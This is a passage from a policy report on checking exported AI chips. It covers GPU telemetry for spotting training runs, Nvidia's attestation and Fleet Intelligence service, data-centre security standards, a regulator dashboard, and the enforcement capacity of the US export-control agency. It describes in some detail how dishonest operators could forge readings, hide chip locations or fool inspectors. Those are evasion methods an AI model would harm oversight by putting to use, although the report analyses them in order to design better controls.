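None of this work has yet tested a real cluster of thousands of GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari used up to eight at a time. The simulated data centre gave 90% of its AI power to one job, so a tenant training a model on a small part of a large site would presumably be harder to find. The meter detects a regular cycle, so any other load with a similar cycle would also set it off.

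False alarms are a bigger problem in practice than they appear from the accuracy figures, because most chips at most times are probably not doing anything forbidden. Suppose 100 GPUs out of 10,000 are secretly training and the rest are doing other work. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, which detects 98.9% of training and wrongly flags 3.06% of other work, would flag about 99 of the 100 and about 303 of the other 9,900, so about three in four flags would be wrong. Raising the threshold for flagging a chip would reduce false alarms, as would waiting for many suspicious readings in a row. Kimpson and colleagues use a full day of readings to bring false alarms down to 0.1% per run. Even with these measures, a regulator would be wrong to treat a flag as proof rather than a reason to question the operator.

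### Readings that the operator controls

Whether a regulator can trust the counters depends on who wants to hide something. A tenant who rents GPUs usually controls only its own software, while the data centre reads the counters from a layer below it, so the tenant can disguise its work but can't easily falsify the readings. An operator controls the whole machine. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that someone with that level of control can reset, forge or suppress the counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log of its use. Rahman and Tajdari accept this, and their results hold only if hardware protects the counters, signs the readings and prevents the monitoring software from being replaced.

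Dishonest operators matter most for export controls, because the front companies in the smuggling estimates ran real clouds. One way to monitor them is to measure from outside the server, with an inspector's clamp or meter. The operator can't reprogram such a sensor from the server, and would have to change what the chips do to change its readings. But somebody has to install the sensor and guard it. Putting a probe on every GPU would be a large undertaking, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect it to need continuous on-site monitoring. A meter for the whole building is far more practical. Kimpson and colleagues find that it must take at least two readings a second, so the power figures that Malaysia plans to collect would probably show only whether the chips were running.

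Monfared and colleagues propose giving the GPU timed tasks. In one, the regulator's computer sends the GPU two large tables of random numbers to multiply, checks the answer and records how long it took. A busy GPU takes longer, so one that its owner has declared idle should answer at full speed. Another task fills the GPU's memory and times how quickly the GPU can reach the data, which reveals whether the memory was already holding something else.

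These tests are offered as indicators rather than proof. Running them takes power and time away from paying work, and a congested network could make an idle chip look busy. An operator might also keep a spare GPU to answer the tests, so a regulator would need to tie each answer to a particular chip, for example with the signing key that location checks use.

### Proposals to report large training runs

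Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the model parameters held in their memory. Inspectors would later examine the records from a sample of chips, and developers would keep enough information to prove how they had trained any models the inspectors found. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could secretly gather a large number. Inspectors would learn far more than they can from power readings, but the chips would need new firmware, and the inspectors would receive evidence about some of AI companies' most valuable secrets.

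In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed relying less on the chip itself. They argued that companies that rent out computing power are well placed to act as intermediaries for regulators. A cloud company already knows from billing how many chips each customer uses and for how long, which is enough to pick out very large jobs. It could then use technical data or a trained classifier to see which of those jobs look like training, and ask customers to declare what they are running. They cite a classifier that reached 95% accuracy on the MIT data. All the jobs in that data were training jobs, so the figure doesn't show that the classifier can tell training from other work, but the experiments of 2026 provide that evidence.

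A customer can stay below a reporting threshold by splitting a job. If a developer divided a run of 10²⁵ operations equally among five cloud companies, each would see only 2 × 10²⁴. Rahman and Tajdari report that other researchers have argued that governments could detect such splitting, provided that each company can recognise training on its own machines. Someone would also have to add the companies' reports together.

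Governments have so far required developers to do the reporting. A US executive order issued in October 2023 made them report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, along with their cybersecurity practices, until the government rescinded the order in January 2025. The 750 H100s in the example would need almost 11 years to reach that threshold.

The EU still requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ operations. They can estimate the count from either the GPUs they used or the model's design, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an annex on the calculation. Because the EU's AI Act applies to models on the European market, a Chinese company that trained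 a model in Johor for use in China would have no reason to notify the Commission.

The BIS rule of November 2026 adopts part of Heim's idea by requiring suppliers to ask data centres about their customers. Suppliers must ask who owns each customer and how much computing power it can use, but not how many operations it performed or whether it was training a model. Reporting chip-hours per customer as well would take little extra work, because the figures are already on the invoices. BIS could then ask for telemetry only from the few customers whose rentals were large enough to matter.

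A newer proposal, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), would keep the telemetry in the data centre, where a secure processor would check properties of the work automatically. A language model running locally could read the usage statistics and logs for signs that the work was disguised. Because the model would run on site, the developer would have good evidence that no other information was leaving. The design is untested, and the language model could make mistakes or miss a clever disguise.

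### Who is using the chip, and for what

The list of data that Fleet Intelligence collects includes the server's name, its internet addresses and each GPU's serial number, but not the customer's name. A cluster in Johor that trains a model for a university in Singapore can have the same power draw, hour by hour, as one that trains the same model for a Chinese firm's subsidiary. Only the operator's contracts and know-your-customer checks can distinguish the two, and if the tenant is a front company, the contract may not name the real customer.

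Telemetry is also poor evidence of what a model is for. If two developers train the same network on the same hardware, one on medical journals and the other on computer viruses, the chips perform almost identical arithmetic. Rahman and Tajdari present this limitation as an advantage because it protects customers' privacy. Finer measurements can leak business secrets.

The November rule's exclusion for recommender systems has the same problem. Checking that a tenant runs nothing else would mean telling one kind of network from another. The MIT experiment tested this on 26 kinds, including image, language and graph networks but no recommender systems. Telemetry can still contradict a false declaration. If a tenant says that it only serves a finished model, but its GPUs show the regular, synchronized pattern of training for three weeks, the operator can ask about that discrepancy.

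It is even harder to tell from a chip's counters whether a model's output does harm. A chatbot runs forward passes whether it is explaining a recipe or how to break into a hospital's network, and the counters record power, memory traffic and tensor core activity in both cases. Telling the two apart would require reading the text. Some misuse also needs so little computing power that it would never stand out in the readings.

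## Reporting whether chips and sites are secure

A regulator can rely on a chip's telemetry only if the chip is still in the state its maker approved. A GPU can supply signed evidence about its own firmware, and Nvidia already checks such evidence daily for customers who install Fleet Intelligence on suitable chips. A GPU cannot detect whether the building keeps out thieves and intruders, so that information has to come from the operator and from people who visit the site.

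### How a chip shows that nobody has altered it

Engineers call the signed evidence attestation. (The drafters of the Chip Security Act use the same word for a company's signed statement that it can account for its chips.) Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the process on Nvidia's H100 by intercepting messages between the chip and its software, because Nvidia publishes few details. Their work and Nvidia's documentation together give this sequence:

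1. The factory burns a unique secret key into fuses in the silicon. Only a small security processor inside the GPU can read the key, and nobody can change it.
2. When the GPU starts, a security processor checks that Nvidia signed the firmware before letting it run.
3. The GPU measures its firmware and settings. A measurement is normally a hash, a short code computed from the data, which comes out completely different if anyone alters a single bit.
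4. The GPU puts the measurements in a report and signs it with a key derived from the identity in its silicon. Location checks rely on the same identity.
5. Software on the server sends the report to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which checks the signature and compares the measurements with the values it expects.
6. The service issues a signed result, and Fleet Intelligence shows the operator a pass or a fail.

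The expected values come from files called Reference Integrity Manifests. Nvidia generates them for each new version of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU. According to Nvidia, the comparison covers the hardware configuration, the firmware, the state in which the hardware started, its settings during operation and the low-level code that the driver loads. It also covers a block of signed proprietary data that Nvidia does not describe.

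Suppose an operator in Johor writes altered firmware to make a B200 under-report its activity. The chip should refuse to run the firmware because Nvidia has not signed it. If the operator got around that check, the firmware's measurement should no longer match the manifest, and the chip would fail attestation. The operator could not edit the attestation report to hide the mismatch without the key to sign the new version.

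Nvidia also signs the result, so the operator could forward it to BIS, which could confirm that it came from Nvidia without handling the measurements. Since version 1.5, customers have also been able to request an inventory report as a PDF with Nvidia's digital signature, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes. The signature shows that nobody edited the file after Nvidia produced it, but the operator may not have enrolled every machine.

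A regulator that did not want to depend on Nvidia's service could run its own verifier. Intel offers one that checks Nvidia GPUs locally, but it still gets the manifests and the status of each certificate from Nvidia, so whoever runs it has to trust Nvidia's description of a healthy chip.

### Which chips Nvidia can check

Fleet Intelligence reads telemetry from more generations of chip than it can attest:

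| Generation | Example | Telemetry | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | Yes | No |
| Ada Lovelace | L40 | Yes | No |
| Hopper | H100, H200 | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | B200, B300 | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Rubin GPUs | Yes | Yes |

The gap at Hopper is in the product rather than the chip, as the 2025 location test on an H100 suggested. Nvidia's *Attestation Examples* cover Hopper GPUs, singly and in groups, and Gu and colleagues extracted signed reports from an H100. Nvidia built these tools for confidential computing, a mode that encrypts a tenant's data so that the data centre cannot read it, but Fleet Intelligence attests GPUs in the ordinary mode, according to Nvidia's *RPM Installation* guide.

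BIS could therefore ask for attestation from the H100s already abroad, but their operators would have to set it up separately and probably change how the machines run, which might be a burden. On the server that Gu and colleagues tested, confidential computing worked with only one GPU at a time, which would rule out training a large model. Nvidia's examples for groups of GPUs suggest that this restriction has since eased.

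Nvidia supports attestation on some of its network cards and its newest NVLink switch as well as on its GPUs, according to its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. Checking network cards is useful because an intruder who controls one may be able to interfere with data passing between servers, even if the GPUs are secure. Nvidia's service covers only its own products, so a regulator would need a separate arrangement for AMD's accelerators, which US export rules also cover.

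### What a pass or a fail is worth

A GPU can fail attestation even if nobody has tampered with it. Nvidia repairs some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off faulty memory channels, which changes the measurements that attestation checks. Nvidia warned customers that repaired GPUs could fail with certain driver versions. A regulator who sees a failed result should start by asking for the driver version and the repair record. Inventory data can also be misleading. Until version 1.3, Fleet Intelligence showed duplicate serial numbers for some Blackwell GPUs. Smugglers copy serial numbers onto fake servers, so an inspector could easily have mistaken the bug for fraud.

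Passing an attestation check is good evidence only that a genuine Nvidia chip had approved firmware and settings when the check ran. Nvidia describes attestation as confirming that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended", but "intended" here means intended by Nvidia. A B200 smuggled to Shenzhen would pass as easily as one in Johor, because the smugglers' customers want a working chip and have no reason to alter it.

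Nvidia designed the system to protect data on a machine that an untrustworthy person might control. Gu and colleagues note that the design assumes such a person may unplug a GPU or reassign it to another virtual machine. Attestation is therefore not meant to detect that a GPU has been moved, and *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* makes the same point about location. Passing attestation does not identify the owner or renter either, since the key stays the same when someone resells the chip, and the measurements are the same whoever rents it.

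The service does provide one clue to location, because Nvidia records the internet address and unique identity of each GPU that uses it. A request from an address in Shenzhen would be worth investigating, but a buyer there could hide the address with a VPN or never use the service.

Outsiders also find it hard to judge how robust the system is, though governments may soon rely on it. Most of the code is closed, and Gu and colleagues found that an Nvidia talk and Nvidia's patents describe different processors in the chip as handling attestation. They think this doesn't affect security, because both processors are in the trusted part of the GPU.

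A more serious limit of the design is that a person with physical access to a server can undermine the protected hardware on which attestation rests, as shown by 2025 research described in Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses*. AMD (2025) replied that its protection does not cover physical attacks and that it plans no fix. Intel took the same position on the earlier attacks, although it recommended a setting on its newer processors that helps against some of them. Intel (2025) kept that position when the researchers extended their work in October. Intel added that anyone relying on attestation should understand how well the owner physically protects the machines.

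Intel's advice is reasonable for a hospital that rents servers from a large cloud company, which guards its buildings and has a reputation to lose. In export control, the operator controls access to the building and may be the suspect. A pass from a new company in a rented warehouse should therefore count for less than one from a site that independent assessors have visited. Intel also suggests that owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold. BIS could similarly keep a list of the device identities that belong at each site.

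### What a report on a site would contain

Site security matters to export control because thieves can steal both the chips and the models trained on them. A trained model consists of its weights, also called parameters. A model with 405 billion weights, at 16 bits each, takes up 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Someone who copied the weights could run the model without repeating the training.

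A useful report would consist of entries that an assessor could check:

| Subject | What the operator would report | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical access | Who can enter the server halls; which equipment left the building, and why | Door logs, camera footage, removal records |
| Staff | Who can open servers or administer them, and how the operator vetted them | Lists of accounts, personnel files |
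| Networks | Which outside connections reach the machines, and how the operator separates tenants | Network settings, results of test attacks |
| Model weights | Where copies are, who can read them, how much data leaves the site | Encryption settings, transfer logs |
| Incidents | What happened, when staff noticed, what is missing | Repair tickets, police reports |

The wording of such a report matters as much as the headings. An inspector can check a specific statement, such as "Two servers left for repair in Singapore on 4 November and came back on the 18th", accompanied by the serial numbers, and the operator signs it knowing that it could be found false. "The site maintains robust physical security" is too vague to test.

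Incident reports are the hardest security information to get, because an operator that admits to a break-in may lose its next shipment of chips. A rule would need a short reporting deadline and a much heavier penalty for concealing an incident than for the incident itself. The Senate version of the Chip Security Act would make exporters report tampering with chips, but it would not require anything from a data centre if a visitor stole a drive.

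### Standards to measure a site against

A regulator could use FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government approves cloud services for its agencies, instead of writing its own standard. The programme's top level, FedRAMP High, is for data, such as police records, whose loss could do severe or catastrophic harm. A provider must satisfy about 400 controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue, and independent assessors test them. The controls cover much of what a regulator would ask about, including visitor records, staff vetting and incident reporting. One requires the provider to authorise and record equipment that enters or leaves the facility, and an inspector looking for diverted servers would want to see that record first.

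BIS drew on FedRAMP High for the security conditions in the Diffusion Rule, which it later withdrew. A data centre in Abu Dhabi with no US agencies as customers would probably not seek FedRAMP approval, but an assessor could test it against the same requirements. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle already run services at this level in the United States, so at least those companies would know what to expect.

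FedRAMP's controls are for government data in general. In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, published a framework specifically for protecting model weights. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, explains that it covers 38 ways of stealing weights and estimates how feasible each is for different kinds of attacker. The framework has five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it should stop:

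| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | The most capable states, in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable states, when the target is a top priority |

If a Gulf data centre stored one of the leading American models, Chinese intelligence would probably treat it as a serious target, so level 3 would be too low. Level 5 is extremely demanding because it assumes attackers with skills years ahead of anything publicly known. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first revision appeared in May 2026, is an attempt to turn level 5 into requirements for data centres. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends RAND's approach from model weights to research know-how. It points out that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of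 this know-how away, which makes vetting staff more important than locking up drives.

FedRAMP is the better basis for a report for now, because assessors already test against it and the results are comparable between sites. RAND's levels are a better guide to what the report should achieve, but no public body certifies a data centre at level 4. The levels also describe how well a developer protects its weights everywhere, not only in data centres. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that some developers still keep weights on staff laptops.

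Both standards help operators who want to keep intruders out, but neither was written with dishonest operators in mind. A front company could pass every test of its physical and network security and still rent its GPUs to a customer that US rules forbid.

### What licences and Gulf deals require

A January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already requires exporters applying to send chips of up to about the H200's level to China to describe the physical security at the customer's site. The exporter must also verify that customers who rent the computing power will not share model weights trained on the chips with anyone not listed in the application, unless BIS agrees. The limit on weights is unusual and worth copying, because it covers the models trained on the chips as well as the chips themselves.

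But applicants can describe the site however they choose, because BIS set no standard for the description. BIS expected the rule to bring 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork, or about 17 minutes per application. Such estimates are often unrealistic, but 17 minutes is not enough time to assess a data centre. BIS does promise to check applicants' certifications routinely, using whatever methods it thinks appropriate.

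The public knows less about what Washington has required in the Gulf. On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported a limit of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for each. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them. It said BIS was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that officials had not settled all the details. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (Middle East Institute, January 2026) called for a clear roadmap for Gulf exports and raised the question of publishing the requirements.

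In July 2026, BIS removed the licence requirement for approved buyers in the Emirates. These are the country's government agencies, G42 and its cloud company Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The rule sets no security standard for data centres and does not list the sites. The address column for G42 and Core42 contains only the word "reserved". The provision closest to site security makes it easier for the American companies to import thermal cameras and similar equipment for their data centres.

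BIS normally attaches conditions to a licence, so a buyer that needs no licence has no such conditions to meet. The November 2025 requirements presumably still apply to chips that G42 bought under that approval, but it is unclear whether anything similar covers later purchases. BIS justifies the change by citing the Emirates' own export controls and their cooperation with an American export control officer stationed there.

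In The Bulwark's *How Iran Blew Up Trump's Gulf AI Deals*, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace object that the administration promised "robust" security conditions and then dropped them. They argue that American companies and agencies will find it much harder to protect model weights stored in the Emirates. The rules on prohibited users and uses still apply to the approved buyers, but the two critics are right about site security, because the July rule selects trusted companies and leaves them to secure their own buildings.

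BIS will soon have a chance to change this. Its approval of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or BIS renews it. Nobody seems to know what becoming an American company would involve, and EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export control experts had never seen such a condition. June Park of Singapore Management University, interviewed in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep its status without restructuring. If the two companies apply for renewal, BIS could ask for an independent assessment of each site in return, which would protect weights better than changing where the companies are registered.

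The war with Iran has exposed data centres to military attack, a danger that most discussions of their security leave out. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. In September, Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of its Emirati zones. The Emirates now plan to spread a five-gigawatt AI campus over several places and are considering air defences and underground sites, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Inspectors would then have more sites to assess. A dishonest operator could also blame an attack for missing GPUs, so inspectors would need a list of each site's GPU serial numbers, made before the attack, to compare with the wreckage.

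## Combining the data in a dashboard

A list of serial numbers becomes useful when someone compares it with what the chips report. The other data are also more useful in combination. If a GPU passes attestation, responds promptly from Johor and has drawn almost no power for a month, a front company may be holding it in a rack for a buyer. Nobody would suspect this from any one of those readings. A dashboard shows such readings for many chips and sites in one place. Nvidia already runs one, Fleet Intelligence, but built it for the companies that operate its chips, not for governments.

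### From the chip to the operator's screen

Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. The company drew on its experience running several hundred thousand GPUs in its own cloud. The service is free and, for most customers, optional. Nvidia describes it as read-only, meaning it cannot change how a GPU is set up.

The part that runs on each server is an agent, a small background program. Nvidia has published its code, so operators can check what it collects. According to Nvidia (2026), it takes up less than 100 megabytes of memory and 1% of the processor's time. Data reach the screen in six steps:

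1. The operator creates a token, a password with an expiry date, on Nvidia's website. It then installs the agent and runs a command containing the token.
2. The service exchanges the token for a longer credential, which the agent stores with the address it will send data to, as Nvidia explains in its instructions.
3. The agent reads the GPU's counters, and also checks the server's processor, disks, network and drivers.
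4. The agent sends the readings to Nvidia's cloud. It separately sends a list of the hardware and a regular "heartbeat", a signal that the agent is still running.
5. On Blackwell and newer GPUs, the agent also forwards the signed evidence for the daily attestation check.
6. The cloud service compares the readings with the machine's history, raises alerts and suggests repairs.

A new server appears on the operator's screen within one to five minutes, according to Nvidia's *Inventory* guide. The operator can then see:

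- a front page with the number of machines and alerts, graphs of use, power and memory, and the share of machines online over the last 10 days;
- an inventory of every enrolled machine, with its location label, its software versions and the time the service last heard from it;
- a page for each machine, with its hardware, its health, its integrity result and its current and past alerts;
- detailed graphs for one machine over a chosen period;
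- reports on inventory and errors, which the operator can download;
- settings for tokens, alerts and how long Nvidia keeps the data, which is 365 days by default.

The time last seen and the 10-day chart would interest a regulator most, because they show which machines have gone quiet.

### What a regulator would have to add

The chart gives the share of *enrolled* machines that are online. If a company buys 1,000 servers, enrols 900 and ships the other 100 to Shenzhen, the chart can still show 100%. A regulator therefore needs a list of machines that does not come from the operator, such as the register of exported chips that the Chip Security Act would allow.

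The Commerce Department has had to gather such records case by case. It opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officials a month later, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. With a standing list, investigators could have started comparing records as soon as the case opened.

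The list of exported chips has to record deliveries as well as invoices, because most of the chips sold through Singapore go straight to other countries. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's chip revenue, but companies there use only about 1% of the chips, according to 2025 figures in HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*.

Enrolment would also have to be compulsory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out in December 2025 that smugglers could decline to install an optional program. Nvidia has since required specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the software, but a shell company that buys from a reseller has no contract with Nvidia. A law could require each new owner of a chip to enrol it.

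Some of the operator's controls would become loopholes in a regulator's system. An operator can delete a machine, shorten the period for which Nvidia keeps data, or mute a type of alert across its whole fleet. It can also have the service automatically remove machines that have been offline for a set time, though Nvidia keeps a record of these removals and leaves the machines in inventory reports. A regulator's system should close an entry only when someone supplies evidence that the chip has been sold, returned or scrapped.

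Fleet Intelligence links a machine to the account that enrolled it, which could belong to a contractor or a subsidiary. A regulator would need the names of the legal owner and its ultimate parent, checked against company registers and updated at every sale. The location label is no more reliable, because the operator chooses it.

The service distinguishes between cloud companies and their tenants, and both can set their own alert rules. But having an account does not mean that a tenant's identity has been checked. The verified identity would have to come from the operator's know-your-customer file, as would the tenant's share of the computing power.

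A regulator would also have to fix the fields and how often operators report them. Nvidia can rename a field when it likes, and did so in version 1.9, when "integrity check" became "verification check" in the data that customers' programs read. (The old names still work.) AMD's software uses different names and definitions again. A workable minimum might look like this:

| Field | Who supplies it | How often |
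|---|---|---|
| Serial number and device identity | Chip maker | Once |
| Owner and ultimate parent | Seller, then each later owner | At every sale |
| Site | Operator, checked by timed replies | At every move, with a daily check |
| Time last seen | Agent | Daily |
| Tensor-core activity and energy used | Chip's counters | Hourly averages, sent daily |
| Attestation result | Chip maker's verification service | Daily |
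| Customers and their chip-hours | Operator's billing records | Monthly |
| Status: in use, in storage, under repair, scrapped | Operator, with evidence | At every change |

This is much less than Fleet Intelligence collects, and it would be easy to store. Even at 1,000 bytes per chip per day, a million chips would produce one gigabyte a day. Computers could do nearly all of the monitoring, which the Atlantic Council warns would require BIS to track millions of data points daily, and people would deal with the exceptions.

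Finally, the dashboard would need rules on access. In Fleet Intelligence, the customer's administrators decide who can log in. For a regulator, the law would have to specify which officials could see a named company's records, whether they could share them with other agencies or governments, and when they had to delete them.

### Who should hold the data

The data could sit with the operator, the chip maker, an independent auditor or a government:

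| Holder | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Commercial data stay on site | A dishonest operator can edit or withhold them |
| Chip maker | Knows its first buyers and already runs the software | Earns money from the companies it would report |
| Independent auditor | Can combine several makers' chips and has no sales to protect | Needs legal access and a payer other than the operator |
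| Government | Can compel answers and compare them with licences and customs records | Must persuade foreign companies to hand over their data, and needs staff to use them |

Leaving the data with the operator is technically simple, because Nvidia's agent can write its readings to local files instead of sending them to the cloud. An inspector could ask for the files during a visit, but nobody outside the operator would notice a missing server until then, which defeats much of the purpose of monitoring.

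Nvidia is the obvious alternative, but it is an awkward choice because it has previously denied any diversion, and it could cover only its own products.

A government can see only what reaches its own records. Singapore may know "exactly how [the chips] are deployed within data centres in Singapore itself," as its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in November. But if a server crosses into Malaysia, it leaves Singapore's records and may never enter Malaysia's. Malaysia's trade minister says he does not know who the importers are.

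The Atlantic Council suggests a partnership between BIS, a chip company and a trusted third party that acts as monitor. This seems the best arrangement. The chip makers would supply serial numbers and attestation results, and the third party, as auditor, would hold the records and compare them every month. BIS would receive only the cases that the auditor could not explain, but would have the right to demand the underlying data. Nvidia's agent can already send readings to any server that accepts a common open format, so the auditor would not have to depend on Nvidia's cloud. BIS should choose the auditor, because an operator could pick a lenient one.

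### Reconciling the list with the signals

Reconciliation means comparing the chips that should be at a site with those that report from it. Take a site that should have 10,000 GPUs. Each month 1% of them, or 100, fall silent because of repairs and failures. One month the operator also sells 20 to a smuggler. The auditor sees 120 silent GPUs, of which 20 are a real problem, so only one alert in six is real. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.)

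The total number of silent GPUs would not reveal the theft. GPUs usually go silent a whole server at a time, so 100 silent GPUs means 12 or 13 servers of eight. That number would often vary by three or four servers by chance, and the 20 stolen GPUs amount to only two and a half. The auditor therefore has to track individual serial numbers.

Time removes most of the false alarms. Suppose that 80 of the 100 faulty GPUs are working again within a month. The auditor is left with 20 faulty GPUs and the 20 stolen ones. Repair and spare-part records then explain 15 of the faulty GPUs, and an inspector asks to see whatever remains:

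| Stage | Faulty GPUs | Diverted GPUs | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent at the end of the first month | 100 | 20 | 17% |
| Still silent a month later | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| No confirmed repair or disposal record | 5 | 20 | 80% |
| Inspector cannot find the GPU on site | 0 | 20 | 100% |

Stolen GPUs could be in Shenzhen within days, so the auditor should ask the operator for an explanation as soon as a GPU stops reporting and use the second month to decide whether to send an inspector. An operator that must account for specific serial numbers in the first week also has less time to invent a story.

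Repair records help only if someone other than the operator confirms them, because the operator could otherwise list the 20 stolen GPUs as broken. If the operator says it returned a GPU to the maker, the maker should have a receipt with the same serial number, and usually a replacement with a new number should have appeared at the site. A scrapped GPU should have a certificate from the recycler. These checks can still fail, since a smuggler could send back a dead GPU with a label copied from a stolen one, and the dead GPU cannot sign a challenge to prove its identity.

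An inspector who visits at the third stage can ask to see all 25 GPUs. Without the dashboard, inspectors would need about 1,500 random checks for a 95% chance of finding even one of the 20 missing GPUs. The visits would also improve later estimates. If inspectors kept finding silent GPUs in a storeroom, the auditor could ask operators to declare stored equipment.

The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on how often chips stop reporting for innocent reasons. Avellar and Grunewald's replacement rate of 0.45% a year would give about four failures a month at this site, and 20 of the 24 alerts would be real. If maintenance and network faults pushed the rate up to 3% a month, only one alert in 16 would be real. Requiring operators to declare planned maintenance in advance is probably the cheapest way to improve the system.

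The auditor could catch GPUs that never enrolled by treating each delivered GPU as silent from the day it was due to come online.

### Who would act on the alerts

At the rates in the example, each million exported chips would produce 12,000 alerts a month, of which about 2,500 would remain after the time and repair checks. Someone would have to investigate those, and BIS still has a small staff, although it has grown.

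The BIS enforcement unit has 299 positions and 25 officials stationed abroad, according to *FY27 BIS Budget*, the bureau head's July testimony to a House committee (Kessler, 2026). In June 2025, Axios (2025) reported 12 officials abroad. The Atlantic Council's count of one officer for all of Southeast Asia dates from that earlier period. Kessler did not break down the 25 by region, so it is unclear how many now cover Malaysia and its neighbours.

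Kessler asked Congress to raise the unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million, which would pay for 669 positions and 65 officials abroad. He also said the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", but the request would only slightly more than double it. *More Guards, No Guides* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, says the plan includes 57 more analysts, the people who would read a dashboard. It also warned in June that Congress might not grant the full amount.

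The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, 1,786 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. These checks cover every kind of controlled product, not only chips. Officers posted abroad carried out about 88% of them. If there were 12 such officers all year, they averaged about 135 checks each, and 25 officers working at that pace could do almost 3,400 a year.

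That might be enough for a well-filtered dashboard. A million GPUs at 10,000 per site would fill 100 sites, and visiting each one quarterly would take 400 checks a year, more than a fifth of the 2025 total. If the same GPUs were spread over 1,000 smaller sites, quarterly visits would take 4,000 checks a year, more than all 25 officers could manage.

BIS would also have to change how it chooses and follows up on its checks. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which examined checks related to Russia and Belarus, found specialists searching millions of shipping records by hand and keeping track in spreadsheets. One specialist looked at shipments up to a year old, another went back five years, and most did not mention using the bureau's guidelines. A monthly list of unexplained serial numbers would at least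 give them all the same starting point.

The specialists also notify the foreign government, the company or both before a visit. Smugglers have set up fake servers to deceive inspectors, so an officer following up an alert should reveal the serial numbers only on arrival. Some visits will still be inconclusive. Of the 676 checks in the Russia audit, 38 found signs of a violation and 94 were "unverified", which can mean the officer could not get in or could not find the company.

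*Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), a second audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, found that 99 of 642 checks on exports to China and Hong Kong over five years were still open. Nobody had carried out 23 of them. Managers at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) learned this from the auditors, partly because the bureau's case system cannot send reminders and supervisors have to open each record to see its status. As a result of the delays, specialists had not put the companies involved in 13 unsatisfactory checks on a watch list.

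BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations and plans to replace its computer systems, but it does not plan to add reminders to the current one. A dashboard that fed alerts into that system could add to the number that nobody has reviewed. Before BIS buys sophisticated analytics, it should make sure every alert has a named official, a deadline and an automatic reminder.

Prosecution is too slow to be the main response. According to the Russia audit, BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case, by which time the chips would be obsolete. Stopping the next shipment is faster. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sale list in the same month as the Commerce Department's visit, but the criminal investigation is still open almost 18 months later. Nvidia could not have used Fleet Intelligence to switch off the missing GPUs, as Tom's Hardware notes, but it could stop supplying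 more.

The auditor should therefore respond first to most alerts, giving the operator perhaps ten days to explain. If the explanation was inadequate, suppliers could pause deliveries while local authorities visited the site. Singapore has said it can help with American checks on companies there. BIS officers could then concentrate on operators that still could not show inspectors their chips, and on countries whose governments would not help.

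## Privacy, commercial cost and trust

An auditor who compared serial numbers, telemetry and customer lists every month would know where much of the world's advanced computing power is, who rents it and how heavily it is used. Most of the companies in those records would have broken no rules, and many would be foreign firms whose governments had no say in the American law. Chipmakers, cloud companies and foreign critics object that monitoring would expose secrets, cost too much and make buyers distrust American chips, though they have decent evidence for some of these claims and very little for others.

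### What the data would reveal

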